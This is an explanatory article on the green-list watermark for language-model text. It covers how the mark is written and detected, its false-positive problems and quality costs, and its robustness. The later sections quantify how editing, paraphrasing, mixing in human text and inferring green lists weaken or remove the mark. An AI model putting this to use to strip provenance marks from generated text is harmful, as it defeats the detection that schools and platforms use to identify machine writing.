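# The Green-List Watermark for Language Model Text (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023)

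## Before 2023: how machine-written text could be recognised

The green-list watermark is a way to mark the text that a language model produces so that a short program can recognise it later. Six researchers at the University of Maryland introduced it in January 2023, about two months after the release of ChatGPT, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping et al., 2023). At each step, the method splits the model's vocabulary pseudorandomly and nudges the model towards one part, the green list. The researchers had in mind misuses such as cheating on coursework, social media bots and fake news. They also worried that machine text would leak into the training data of later models. Attempts to recognise machine text, and to hide signals in text of any kind, go back much further.

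### How a language model writes

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or word fragments, and its vocabulary typically holds 50,000 of them or more. From the prompt and everything written so far, the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

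pₖ = exp(lₖ) / Σᵢ exp(lᵢ)

If only three tokens existed, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The program that runs the model draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. Greedy decoding instead always takes the most probable token, and beam search follows several continuations and keeps the one with the best overall score. With random draws, the same prompt can give a different text each time, and a watermark makes use of this freedom in choosing tokens.

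The freedom in choosing the next token depends on the entropy, meaning how widely the probability spreads over the possible tokens. Entropy is usually measured in bits with Shannon's formula, H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ. Four equally likely tokens give 2 bits, while one token at 99% and another at 1% give about 0.08 bits.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues give two examples of text with very little entropy. One is the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", and the other is `for (i=0; i<n; i++) sum+=array[i]`, a line of code that adds up the entries of a list. In both, the first few tokens almost completely determine the rest. A person and a model would write the same thing, so no test on the text alone can identify which of them wrote it. A watermark can't be added either, because any other token would look odd in the sentence and might break the code.

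### Hashes, keys and statistical tests

A hash function turns an input of any length into a number. The same input always gives the same number, but a slightly different input gives an unrelated one. Pseudorandom numbers come from a fixed rule of this kind. They look random, but anyone who knows the rule and the starting value can reproduce them. If a secret key is mixed into the input, only people who hold the key can do so. Cryptographers call the result a pseudorandom function. Without the key, no feasible computation can distinguish the outputs of a good pseudorandom function from true randomness.

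The other ingredient is a statistical test, which starts from a null hypothesis. This is the default explanation, such as that a coin is fair, and the tester keeps it unless the evidence against it is strong. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. A fair coin gives 65 or more heads in 100 tosses about 0.2% of the time, so 65 heads has a p-value of about 0.002. The p-value is not the probability that the coin is fair, which also depends on how common unfair coins are.

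*Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) tests for a watermark against the null hypothesis that the text is independent of the watermark key. Such a test can report unmarked text as watermarked (a false positive, or type I error) or miss watermarked text (a false negative, or type II error). A stricter threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Which error matters more depends on the use, but a school that checked 5,000 honest essays with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly suspect about 50 students.

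### Looking for a model's habits

*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) divides methods for detecting machine text into two families. Post-hoc detectors leave the model unchanged and check finished text for differences between the model's writing and human writing. Watermarks change how the model writes so that its text contains a specific signal to look for.

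Some post-hoc detectors use a simple statistic such as perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Machine text tends to have low perplexity that varies little from sentence to sentence. Other detectors are classifiers, models trained on examples of human and machine text to tell them apart. By early 2023, GPTZero, built by the Princeton undergraduate Edward Tian, was popular with teachers, and OpenAI had released its own classifier. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, told the podcast AXRP (2023) that such tools did better than chance but were far from reliable. Users had found that the tools misclassified parts of the Bible and the American Declaration of Independence as machine text.

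Kirchenbauer and colleagues expected post-hoc detection to get harder. It relies on measurable differences between a model's text and human writing, and developers train language models to imitate human text. They cited a finding that a range of detection methods built for GPT-2 already struggled with its successor, GPT-3. As the differences shrink, the first people to be wrongly flagged are those who write unusually. The paper mentions non-native speakers and people who use software to help them write, for whom a false positive at school could be serious. The forecast has held up badly for wholly machine-written prose. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best detectors now catch 97% of it, with almost no false positives on English human text. However, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues,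 2026) reports that two commercial detectors flagged 38 to 80% of published abstracts after a model had merely refined them.

A second objection to classifiers would apply however good the detectors became. A classifier's false positive rate is measured on one collection of texts and may differ on another. Kuditipudi and colleagues point out that classifiers therefore cannot guarantee a rate in advance for every kind of writing. In a watermark test the key is random, so someone writing without access to it can match it only by chance, whatever their style, and the designer can calculate the probability of a match.

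### Planting a signal in finished text

Images are easy to watermark because they contain a lot of redundancy. A blue field with a few red pixels still looks blue. Text has far fewer places to hide a watermark, because changing a word usually changes the meaning.

In 2001 Mikhail Atallah, Victor Raskin and colleagues at Purdue University hid a watermark in the grammar of sentences. In an example from Purdue News (*Purdue team develops watermark to protect electronic documents*, 2001), the sentence "Ships in the vicinity may provide some additional assistance" becomes "Some additional assistance may be provided by the ships in the vicinity" when marked.

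*Natural Language Watermarking and Tamperproofing* (Atallah, Raskin and colleagues, 2002) describes a watermark made of a string of bits, with each sentence carrying one bit. A program parses each sentence into a tree of its grammatical structure and computes a keyed hash of the tree. One bit of the hash is the bit the sentence carries. If that bit is wrong, the program rearranges the sentence, for example from active to passive, and recomputes the hash until the bit is right. The watermark survives when a word is swapped for a synonym, because the tree stays the same.

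The key also picks out certain sentences as markers, and the sentence after each marker carries one bit of the mark, so each bit takes two sentences. A mark of w bits turns up by chance with probability 2⁻ʷ, so a false positive rate of about 1 in 65,000 requires 16 bits, or at least 32 sentences. The method therefore suited long reports and manuals.

The rewriting also made the text worse. Topkara, Riccardi and colleagues, in *Natural Language Watermarking*, list the grammatical changes available in English, including one that turns "I like bagels" into "Bagels, I like", which keeps the meaning but little of the style. Their prototype parsed news sentences from the Reuters corpus and rebuilt them from the parse. It reached 0.45 on BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with a reference text. Harmless changes of word order also lower BLEU, so the figure somewhat overstates the damage.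 Still, the parsers of the time made mistakes on roughly a tenth of what they analysed, and any program that rebuilds sentences from a parse will carry such mistakes into the text.

### Planting a signal during writing

A system that generates text can add a watermark as it writes, so nobody has to rewrite the text afterwards. Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues (2011), in *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*, used this approach for machine translation at Google. They biased the system towards translations with particular features, which a statistical test could detect later. They acknowledged that making the mark easier to detect made the translations worse.

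Fang, Jaggi and Argyraki (2017), in *Generating Steganographic Text with LSTMs*, came closer to what the Maryland group would do, but their aim was to let two people exchange secret messages that look like ordinary tweets or emails. Sender and receiver share a random division of the vocabulary into equal bins, and each bin stands for a block of bits. With four bins, a block is two bits long. To send a block, the sender's language model considers only the words in the matching bin and writes the most probable one. In the paper's example, the bits 10 00 01 10 11 become "I am attaching an NDA". The receiver looks up each word's bin to recover the bits.

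Hiding a message usually made the text less fluent. On Twitter data, the model's perplexity was 135 with no hidden message, 191 with two bins, 381 with four and 833 with eight. One of the poorer tweets from the four-bin version starts "where else were u making?". Putting the ten most common tokens in every bin lowered the eight-bin figure to 477, but those tokens carry no message, so the capacity fell from 3 bits per word to about 1.5.

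Restricting the model to certain bins of words causes problems when entropy is low. After "Barack" there is one sensible next word, and if it lies in a forbidden bin, the model has to write something else. Dai and Cai (2019), in *Towards Near-imperceptible Steganographic Text*, quantify this distortion for a version that samples at random within the bin. With 2ᵏ bins, the distortion at each step is k − H(B) bits, where H(B) is the entropy of the model's probability across the bins. The distortion is zero if the bins hold equal shares of the probability and close to k bits if one bin holds nearly all of it. A strict rule of allowed and forbidden words therefore distorts the text little where the model has many good options and a lot where it has only one.

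### Aaronson's sampling rule

Aaronson found a way around this drawback in the autumn of 2022, while working on safety at OpenAI. His *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* gives two reasons against relying instead on an archive of everything the company's model wrote, which OpenAI could have searched on request. Answering queries about the archive might reveal how other people had used the model, and some texts, such as a list of the first hundred primes, would match no matter who wrote them.

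The alternative replaces the random draw of each token with a pseudorandom one. The lecture, in November 2022, gave only the outline, and Aaronson spelled out the rule on AXRP the following April:

1. The model computes its probabilities as usual. Call the probability of candidate token i pᵢ.
2. A pseudorandom function takes the secret key, the last few tokens and the candidate itself, and returns a number rᵢ between 0 and 1. Aaronson was using runs of five tokens, that is, four tokens of context and the candidate.
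3. The program picks the candidate with the largest value of rᵢ^(1/pᵢ).

Suppose two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the function returns 0.5 for the first and 0.9 for the second. The values to compare are 0.5^1.25 ≈ 0.42 and 0.9^5 ≈ 0.59, so the less likely token is chosen. If its number had been 0.8, its value would have been about 0.33 and the first token would have been chosen. A less probable token therefore generally needs a number closer to 1 to be chosen.

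The exponent 1/pᵢ ensures that candidate i wins with probability pᵢ. If rᵢ is uniformly random, rᵢ^(1/pᵢ) falls below x with probability x^pᵢ, so its density is pᵢ·x^(pᵢ−1). Candidate i wins with the value x if all the others fall below x, which happens with probability x^(1−pᵢ) because the candidates' probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying this by the density gives pᵢ for every x between 0 and 1, so the total probability that candidate i wins is also pᵢ. Aaronson, in *Theory and AI Alignment*, describes the trick as changing how the program uses the model's probabilities without changing the probabilities themselves.

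The detector needs neither the model nor the prompt. It recomputes r for each token in the text and adds up log(1/(1−r)). With natural logarithms, a token in unmarked text contributes 1 on average. A watermarked token chosen from four equally likely options contributes about 2.08 on average, because the rule favours large r. A token that was certain to appear contributes 1 on average, as in unmarked text, so it provides no evidence of a watermark. Aaronson proved that the number of tokens the test needs grows with the inverse square of the average entropy per token, so halving the entropy quadruples the length required. In a prototype by Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, a few hundred tokens gave a reasonable signal.

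A watermark is distortion-free if it leaves each token's probability unchanged when averaged over all possible keys. Aaronson's rule meets this definition for any single token. It fails the stricter definition used by Kuditipudi and colleagues, which requires the whole text to have the same distribution as the model's ordinary output. With a fixed key, the same few tokens of context always give the same numbers, so certain word sequences come up too often. Kuditipudi and colleagues saw some tokens keep repeating in answers to prompts such as "Give me a list of 20 movies". Using more tokens of context makes such repeats rarer, but editing a single word then removes more of the signal.

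Aaronson never published a paper on the scheme, which OpenAI chose not to deploy. He recalls in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* that by the time he sat down to write one, the field seemed to have absorbed the idea and moved on. In January 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues at Maryland had little information about the scheme beyond his lecture. They noted that it biased the model's output rather than dictating it, as Fang and colleagues' method had done. They guessed that it hashed runs of tokens, and hoped to make a fuller comparison once details appeared.

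They set out five properties that they wanted from a watermark of their own, and keeping the model's probabilities exactly as they were was not one of them:

- Anyone with the detection algorithm can find the mark without access to the model or its parameters.
- A standard language model can write marked text without retraining.
- A contiguous piece of the text is enough for detection, so the mark still shows when someone pastes part of an answer into a longer document.
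- Nobody can remove the mark without changing a significant fraction of the tokens.
- The detector gives a rigorous statistical measure of confidence that the mark is there.

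## January 2023: how the green-list watermark is written and detected

Kirchenbauer and colleagues start with a rule that is too crude for real use but easy to analyse, the hard red list. For each new token, the program that runs the model takes four steps:

1. It computes the model's probabilities for the next token as usual.
2. It hashes the previous token and uses the result to seed a random number generator.
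3. With that generator it splits the vocabulary at random into two equal parts, the green list and the red list.
4. It draws the next token from the green list only.

The same previous token always gives the same split, so anyone who knows the hash function and the generator can rebuild the lists from the text alone. Someone who writes without knowing the rule picks a red token about half the time. Their chance of avoiding red for 12 tokens in a row is 1 in 4,096 (2¹²), and for 20 tokens it is about 1 in a million. Even a short tweet by a watermarked model would therefore be detectable.

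The hard rule, like the word bins of Fang and colleagues, can forbid the only sensible next word. If "Obama" is on the red list after "Barack", the model can never write "Barack Obama", because "Barack" always produces the same lists.

### The soft rule

The soft rule allows red tokens but makes green ones more likely. It has two settings. The green share γ (gamma) is the fraction of the vocabulary on the green list, which no longer has to be half. The boost δ (delta) is a constant that the program adds to the logit of every green token before the softmax. If G is the green list and R the red list, the new probability of a green token k is

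p̂ₖ = exp(lₖ + δ) / (Σ_{i in R} exp(lᵢ) + Σ_{i in G} exp(lᵢ + δ))

A red token's probability has the same denominator, but its numerator is exp(lₖ). In other words, the program multiplies the probability of every green token by e^δ and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. With δ = 2, the multiplier is about 7.4.

Suppose the model is choosing between two equally likely words, one green and one red. The green word's probability rises from 50% to 7.4/(7.4 + 1), or 88%. If the red word instead starts at 99% and the green one at 1%, the red word's probability falls only to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.01 × 7.4), or 93%. The model will therefore usually still choose "Obama", and the watermark mainly affects choices where the model has several good options. A larger boost brings the soft rule closer to the hard one.

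### Counting green tokens

The detector rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. Under the null hypothesis, the writer knew nothing of the lists, so each token is green with probability γ. A single token then adds γ to the expected count and γ(1 − γ) to its variance. If the tokens are independent, a text of T tokens has an expected count of γT and a variance of Tγ(1 − γ). The z-score is the distance from the expected count in standard deviations:

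z = (green count − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

For the first figure in their paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues gave a model a paragraph from the paper to continue, with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2. The watermarked continuation has 36 tokens, so 9 should be green by chance, with a standard deviation of √6.75 ≈ 2.6. The detector found 28. The formula gives (28 − 9)/2.6 ≈ 7.3, although the figure shows 7.4. A continuation without the watermark scored 0.31.

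The p-value of 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ in the figure comes from the normal distribution, which is a poor approximation this far into the tail when the text is short. Adding up the exact binomial probabilities of 28 or more green tokens gives about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, which is nearly a thousand times larger but still far too small for chance to be a plausible explanation.

The paper mostly uses a threshold of z = 4. Under the hard rule, 16 green tokens in a row are enough to reach it. In the normal approximation, 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts exceed the threshold, so a detector that checked a million human texts would wrongly flag about 30. The exact rate depends on the settings, and is about 6 in 100,000 for 200 tokens and γ = 0.25.

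### Entropy and the expected count

How many green tokens the soft rule produces depends on how much choice the model has. To predict the number, Kirchenbauer and colleagues define a measure they call spike entropy, which is low when one or a few tokens hold most of the probability:

S = Σₖ pₖ / (1 + m·pₖ), where m = (1 − γ)(e^δ − 1) / (1 + (e^δ − 1)γ)

Their theorem concerns a text of T tokens whose spike entropy averages at least S*. If the lists are truly random, the expected number of green tokens is at least

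T · S* · γe^δ / (1 + (e^δ − 1)γ)

With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the last factor is 0.88 and m is about 0.76. Spike entropy then ranges from 0.57, when one token is certain, to almost 1, when the probability is spread evenly over a large vocabulary. The guaranteed share of green tokens therefore ranges from 50%, which is no better than chance, to 88%. Between these extremes, the bound is somewhat lower than the true share. For two equally likely words, the bound is 64%, but the true share is 69% if their colours are independent. Both words are green a quarter of the time, both are red a quarter of the time, and otherwise the green one is chosen with probability 88%.

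In the paper's experiment, texts of 200 tokens had an average spike entropy of 0.807. The theorem predicts at least 142.2 green tokens, and the researchers counted 159.5 on average. A z-score of 4 requires just over 128 green tokens, so a typical text easily passes that threshold.

### Tests on news text

The experiments used OPT-1.3B, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters that Meta released in 2022. The researchers cut off the ends of news-like web pages from the C4 dataset and had the model write new endings of about 200 tokens, keeping the original endings as human text for comparison. They generated about 500 continuations for each setting. The table shows the share of continuations that the detector caught when the program drew tokens at random and when it used beam search with eight parallel continuations.

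| Boost δ | Green share γ | Random draws, z = 4 | Random draws, z = 5 | Beam search, z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 76.7% | 50.4% | 87.3% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 72.9% | 48.2% | 81.9% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 98.4% | 97.8% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 99.4% | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |

Beam search strengthens the watermark because it compares whole continuations by their boosted scores, so it tends to keep those with many green tokens. In the paper's measurements, it produced a strong watermark with very little increase in perplexity.

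Most of the texts the detector missed had low entropy. At δ = 2 and γ = 0.5, it caught all 375 continuations outside the lowest quarter for spike entropy. One miss, which scored −1.13, was a sports report in which the model reproduced a player's quotation word for word, presumably from its training data. Because the watermarked model wrote the same words as the human journalist, the text carried no detectable watermark. Another miss, which scored 2.40, was an ice hockey update in a fixed template, full of times and statistics.

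The high detection rates come from favourable conditions. OPT-1.3B was small even in 2023 (GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters), and continuing a news story leaves a model more freedom than answering a specific question. The experiments also used too few human texts to measure the false positive rate well. No run produced more than one false positive, but at a rate of 3 in 100,000 the expected number among 500 human texts is only 0.015, so a much higher true rate could easily have gone unnoticed.

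### Repeated phrases and false positives

The z-test assumes that the colours of different tokens are independent, and repetition breaks this assumption. If "Obama" is green after "Barack" once, it is green after "Barack" every time. Suppose a human text has 200 tokens, γ = 0.25, and one green pair of tokens appears 30 times. The other 170 tokens contribute 42.5 green ones on average, so the average total is 72.5 instead of the 50 expected under independence. One pair that happens to be green therefore raises the average z-score to about 3.7, close to the threshold.

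Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed two remedies for this problem. One is to compute the lists from more than one preceding token (a larger context width h), since longer phrases recur less often. The other, which they preferred, is to count each distinct phrase only once. This can also make the detector more sensitive, because repeated phrases tend to have low entropy and dilute the signal.

*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) reported the first large check. It tested 100,000 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens, in several languages, with ten different keys each, which gave a million results for every context width. The z-test flagged far more passages than the theory predicts. One unmarked passage, about a genus of insects called thrips, contained a long list that repeated the same formatting tokens. Its p-value was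 10⁻²¹, which would normally count as overwhelming evidence of a watermark. Wider contexts brought the error rate closer to the theory, but the p-values would have been reliable only at a width well above 8, and editing destroys such a watermark more easily.

Fernandez and colleagues replaced the normal approximation with the exact binomial probability and scored each combination of context and token only once. The exact test narrowed the gap between the measured rates and the theory. With both corrections, the rates matched the theory for every context width they tried except zero, where a single green list is used for the whole text. The original paper had already suggested counting phrases once but had not tested the effect.

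*Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* (2025) still calls the existing fixes heuristic, because repetitions can occur anywhere in a text and create complicated dependence. The Wikipedia results suggest that the simple fix is good enough for most purposes, but they average over ten keys. A real detector may use one key for years, and under that key a common pair such as "of the" has the same colour in everybody's writing. That key's false positive rate could therefore be somewhat above or below the average, and an operator would do well to measure it on human text before relying on the detector.

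### Changes to the model's probabilities

Another objection is that the boost changes what the model writes, even on average. Suppose the model gives two words probabilities of 80% and 20%, and exactly one of them is green. With δ = 2, the first word's probability rises to 97% if it is green and falls to 35% if it is red, for an average of 66%. If the two colours are instead independent, the words share a colour half the time and the boost cancels out in those cases, so the average is 73%. Under Aaronson's rule, the average would stay at 80%.

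The green-list watermark is therefore not distortion-free. The example shows that its bias does not disappear on average over all keys, although Fernandez and colleagues state that it does. Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling*, prove that both the hard and the soft rule are biased in this sense, and they offer a version that is not. In that version, the program draws a pseudorandom number between 0 and 1. If the number is smaller than the total probability of the green list, the program picks a green token, and otherwise a red one, in proportion to the model's own probabilities within that list. Every token therefore keeps its original probability. The detector can recompute the number, and in watermarked text the numbers that go with green tokens tend to be low.

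Kirchenbauer and colleagues aimed for a small distortion. The soft rule does not change the average quality of a token when all tokens are equally likely or when one token is certain. For cases in between, they prove that the expected surprise of a token, measured as −ln p under the original model, grows by a factor of at most 1 + (e^δ − 1)γ. For δ = 2 and γ = 0.5 this limit is 4.2, which is too loose to be very reassuring. In the 80–20 example with one green word, the increase is about 39%.

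*Mark My Words*, a 2023 comparison of watermarks, answers the objection by arguing that preserving the probabilities is not crucial for ordinary prose. With suitable settings, shifting them did not reduce output quality, and the resulting watermark needed fewer tokens for detection than any other in the comparison. The paper takes the opposite view for code and multiple-choice questions, since one changed token can make the answer wrong.

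### What the boost costs

Kirchenbauer and colleagues claim "negligible impact on text quality" in the abstract of their 2023 paper, but they report lower accuracy on trivia questions in its appendix. They put 50,000 questions to two larger models with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 37.4% to 33.6% for Google's FLAN-UL2, and from 29.6% to 25.9% for BLOOMZ, an open model from the BigScience project. They regard this as close to a worst case. The answers were only 5 to 10 tokens long, and the program always took the most probable token, so the watermark could only leave an answer unchanged or move the model off its first choice. Nobody would expect to detect a watermark in such short answers, but a provider that marks all its output would still lose accuracy on them.

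Fernandez and colleagues found smaller losses on six benchmarks of mathematics, programming and factual questions. With a context width of 1, the average score of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fell from 20.5 to 19.1, and that of the 30-billion version from 32.6 to 32.2. They suggest that better models are less sensitive to small changes in their probabilities. However, they ran these tests at δ = 1, which left hardly any watermark in their other experiments. When a 7-billion-parameter chat model answered ordinary instructions, the detector caught 2% of the answers at δ = 1, 41% at δ = 2 and 77% at δ = 3, with a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. The answers were shorter than the news continuations and the threshold was slightly stricter, but 41% is still far below the 98.4% detected for the news continuations.

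Fixing the watermark's strength first gives a fairer measure of how much it harms task performance. In *Downstream Trade-offs of a Family of Text Watermarks*, Ajith, Singh and Pruthi (2023) considered settings that let the detector catch 75% of 50-token texts with 1% false positives, and chose those that raised perplexity least. They then rescaled each benchmark score so that 0 meant random guessing and 1 meant the model without a watermark. With the original green-list scheme, LLaMA 7B averaged 0.92 over nine tasks. Two stronger models from the same family, LLaMA 13B and Llama 2 7B, averaged 0.94 and 0.93.

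The losses varied a lot between tasks. They were small for multiple-choice questions with long options, because each option contains a similar mix of green and red tokens. Translation scores fell by 5 to 10%. Classification had the largest losses, averaging 10 to 20%, because the possible labels have the same colours in every question if every prompt ends with the same token, such as the colon in "Answer:". With "yes" green and "no" red, the model favours "yes" throughout the test. For one OPT model with γ = 0.25, the damaging arrangement of two labels has a probability of 0.25 × 0.75, or 19%, and it reduced accuracy on a yes/no benchmark to that of random guessing. Most keys therefore do little harm but some ruin the task, which the average loss doesn't show.

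*WaterBench* (2023) reports much larger damage, a fall of over 90% on open-ended instructions for a chat version of Llama 2. Ajith and colleagues object that the benchmark's settings were chosen rather arbitrarily from those that reached the target strength, so a provider could probably do better. Their own figures seem a better guide to how much a well-tuned watermark harms output, at least for models of about 7 billion parameters.

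The Maryland group's main defence is that the boost, δ, can vary. The z-score formula uses the green share and the lists but not δ, so a provider can use a large boost for essays, a small one for code and none for one-word labels, and still check everything with the same detector. In a follow-up, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) used γ = 0.25 and δ = 2 for most of their tests, and described these settings as "extremely detectable, but with marginal cost to generation quality". The evidence largely supports them for long prose. For other text, tuning mostly lets a provider choose which loss to accept, because a smaller boost does less harm to the answer but weakens the watermark.

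## 2023 to 2026: how well the watermark survives editing

Kirchenbauer and colleagues wanted a mark that nobody could remove without changing a significant fraction of the tokens. To show that theirs qualified, they first calculated a worst case for the hard rule. Suppose a marked text has 1,000 tokens, all green, and an editor who knows the lists changes 200 of them. Each change can make two tokens red, the new token and the one after it, because each token determines the lists for the next. At most 400 tokens become red and 600 stay green, so z is still 2 × (600 − 500)/√1000 ≈ 6.3. An editor who doesn't know the lists would produce only about 200 red tokens with the same number of changes, which leaves z near 19.

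The paper concludes that removing the mark from a long text requires changing roughly a quarter of the tokens or more. The margin is smaller than the example suggests, since 219 worst-case changes in 1,000 tokens would bring z below 4. Text written under the soft rule has fewer green tokens to begin with. If 80% are green, as in the paper's news texts, about 120 such changes would be enough.

In a more realistic test, the researchers treated the lists as secret. A second language model, about a third of the size of the first, replaced words at random positions in 500 soft-marked texts of about 200 tokens. The researchers measured the effect with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Replacing 10% of the words lowered the AUC by 0.01. Replacing 30% badly weakened the mark but also tripled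 the text's perplexity. The AUC can understate the damage, however, because it averages over all thresholds, including some that would flag half of all human writing.

### How edits dilute the mark

Editing removes the signal from more tokens than it changes, because a token keeps its signal only if it and the h tokens before it are unchanged. In a simple model where edits fall at random on a share e of the tokens, a token keeps its signal with probability (1 − e)^(h+1). Tokens that lose their signal are green at the chance rate, so the average z-score is multiplied by the same factor.

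The table applies this to the paper's average text, which had 159.5 green tokens out of 200 with γ = 0.5, for a z-score of 8.4. The figures illustrate random edits and are not measurements.

| Context width h | 10% edited | 25% edited | 50% edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one fixed list) | 7.6 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 6.8 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 6.1 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.3 |

With one token of context, the average text's z-score stays above the threshold of 4 after a quarter of the text has changed, but not after half. The z-score grows with the square root of the length, so a half-edited text would need about 725 tokens to reach 4. With four tokens of context, editing a quarter of a 200-token text is enough to hide the watermark.

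Real edits tend to cluster. A writer who rewrites one paragraph and leaves the next alone disrupts fewer contexts than one who changes every fourth word, so more of the watermark survives than the table suggests.

### Context width and secrecy

Narrow contexts perform better in the table, but they make the green lists easier to discover. A provider can keep the lists private by feeding a secret key and the last h tokens into a pseudorandom function. Outsiders then have to send texts to the provider for checking, and the provider has to watch for people who submit many slight variants of the same text.

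A key prevents outsiders from calculating the lists, but they can still infer them from the model's writing. With h = 1, the green words for a common token such as "the" appear unusually often after it. The number of token combinations to learn is the vocabulary size to the power h + 1. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is 2.5 billion at h = 1 and 125 trillion at h = 2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested h = 2 or 3 for the simple scheme.

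They also proposed a rule that partly avoids the trade-off. The colour of a candidate token depends on the candidate itself and on only one of the previous h tokens, which the pseudorandom function selects. Changing a token then alters the colour of each of the next h tokens with probability 1/h, or one token on average, whatever the value of h. Generating text is slower under this rule because the program has to test candidates one at a time.

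Another option is to use several keys, but a detector that tries all of them on every token gets more matches by chance. With five keys and γ = 0.25, about 76% of the tokens in ordinary text would be green under at least one key. The paper therefore suggests switching keys only every 100 to 200 tokens.

*Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, 2023) uses one fixed green list for the whole text (h = 0). This gives up most of the secrecy, but an edit then affects only the token it touches. Zhao and colleagues prove that η insertions, deletions or replacements in a text of n tokens lower the z-score by at most (1 + γ/2)η/√n, as long as η is not too large. For 200 tokens, γ = 0.5 and a starting score of 8.4, this guarantees that z stays above 4 after any 49 edits, even if the editor knows the list. By their analysis, the fixed list is twice as robust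 to edits as the scheme of Kirchenbauer et al.

The drawback of a fixed list is that an observer has only one list to learn. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest replacing the list occasionally. They argue that robustness matters more in practice, and that an attacker without access to the unmarked model would find the list hard to exploit. The Wikipedia test by Fernandez and colleagues showed that a fixed list also makes false positives harder to control.

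### Rewriting by machines and people

In their follow-up study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested complete rewrites. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model wrote the marked texts, using one token of context to set each green list. GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT, and Dipper, a model built for paraphrasing, each rewrote them. The AUC was above 0.999 before the rewriting. It fell by 0.05 to 0.15 for passages of about 200 tokens, and by less than 0.1 for passages that started at 600 tokens, even though GPT-3.5 cut those to about 300.

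The mark survives because paraphrases reuse names, long words and stock phrases. A long word often consists of several tokens, so it carries some of its own context with it. Even a slight surplus of green tokens is detectable in a long enough text. If each token is a fraction ε more likely to be green than chance, the expected z-score reaches a given threshold after

T = z²(1 − γ) / (γε²)

tokens. For z = 4 and γ = 0.25, this is 48/ε². A text in which 30% of the tokens are green instead of 25% (ε = 0.2) needs 1,200 tokens, and halving the surplus quadruples that length.

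The researchers also asked 14 graduate students to rewrite marked answers so that the detector would miss them, while keeping the meaning and approximate length, and offered three $100 gift certificates for the best performers. The students weakened the mark more than either model did, but on average the detector still found it after about 800 tokens, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Because this is an average, the detector would still miss many individual texts of that length. Most emails and social media posts are far shorter.

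Detection rates at a fixed threshold look worse than AUC figures. Zhao and colleagues allowed 1% false positives and had ChatGPT rewrite marked texts of 200 tokens. With the 2023 scheme, the detector caught 57% of continuations of Wikipedia articles but only 33% of answers to questions from Reddit. With the fixed list, it caught 87% and 44%. These rates would be lower at the stricter threshold a school would need.

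Mixing marked text with human writing dilutes the watermark in a different way. At the 80% green share used above, 150 marked tokens score 7.3 on their own, but adding 450 human tokens lowers the score for the whole text to 3.6. In the follow-up study, the AUC fell below 0.7 for 200-token documents that were one-quarter marked, and below 0.85 for 600-token ones, although the paper's introduction gives a figure above 0.95 for a similar case. The researchers therefore designed a detector called WinMax, which finds the continuous stretch of text with the highest z-score. It needs a stricter threshold because the best of many stretches will score fairly high by chance.

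WinMax did much better than the ordinary test when only 10% of a document was marked. The study also tested a searchable archive of everything the model had written, the alternative that Aaronson had rejected. The archive recognised machine paraphrases at least as well as the watermark did, but it did worse on mixed documents, because adding human text made them less similar to the archived text.

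### The impossibility theorem

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) asked whether any watermark could withstand a determined attacker. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without making the text significantly worse. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as a limited number of edits.

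They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

- The attacker can judge whether a text answers the prompt at least as well as the original.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a long series of such changes can lead from any good answer to any other.

An attacker can change the meaning of the text as long as its quality is preserved. A student hiding the origin of an essay, for example, only needs a different essay that would earn the same grade. A watermark with few false positives can mark only a small fraction of the good answers to a prompt. After enough changes that preserve quality, the text is close to a random draw from those good answers and no longer depends on the watermark key, so the detector flags it only about as often as it flags unmarked text.

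In the basic version of the theorem, the attack succeeds with a probability of about (1 − f)/2, where f is the detector's false positive rate. That is 45% when f is 1 in 10 and nearly 50% when f is close to zero. The one half arises because this version makes the second assumption only for answers of at least median quality. If that assumption holds for almost all answers, the probability approaches 1 − f.

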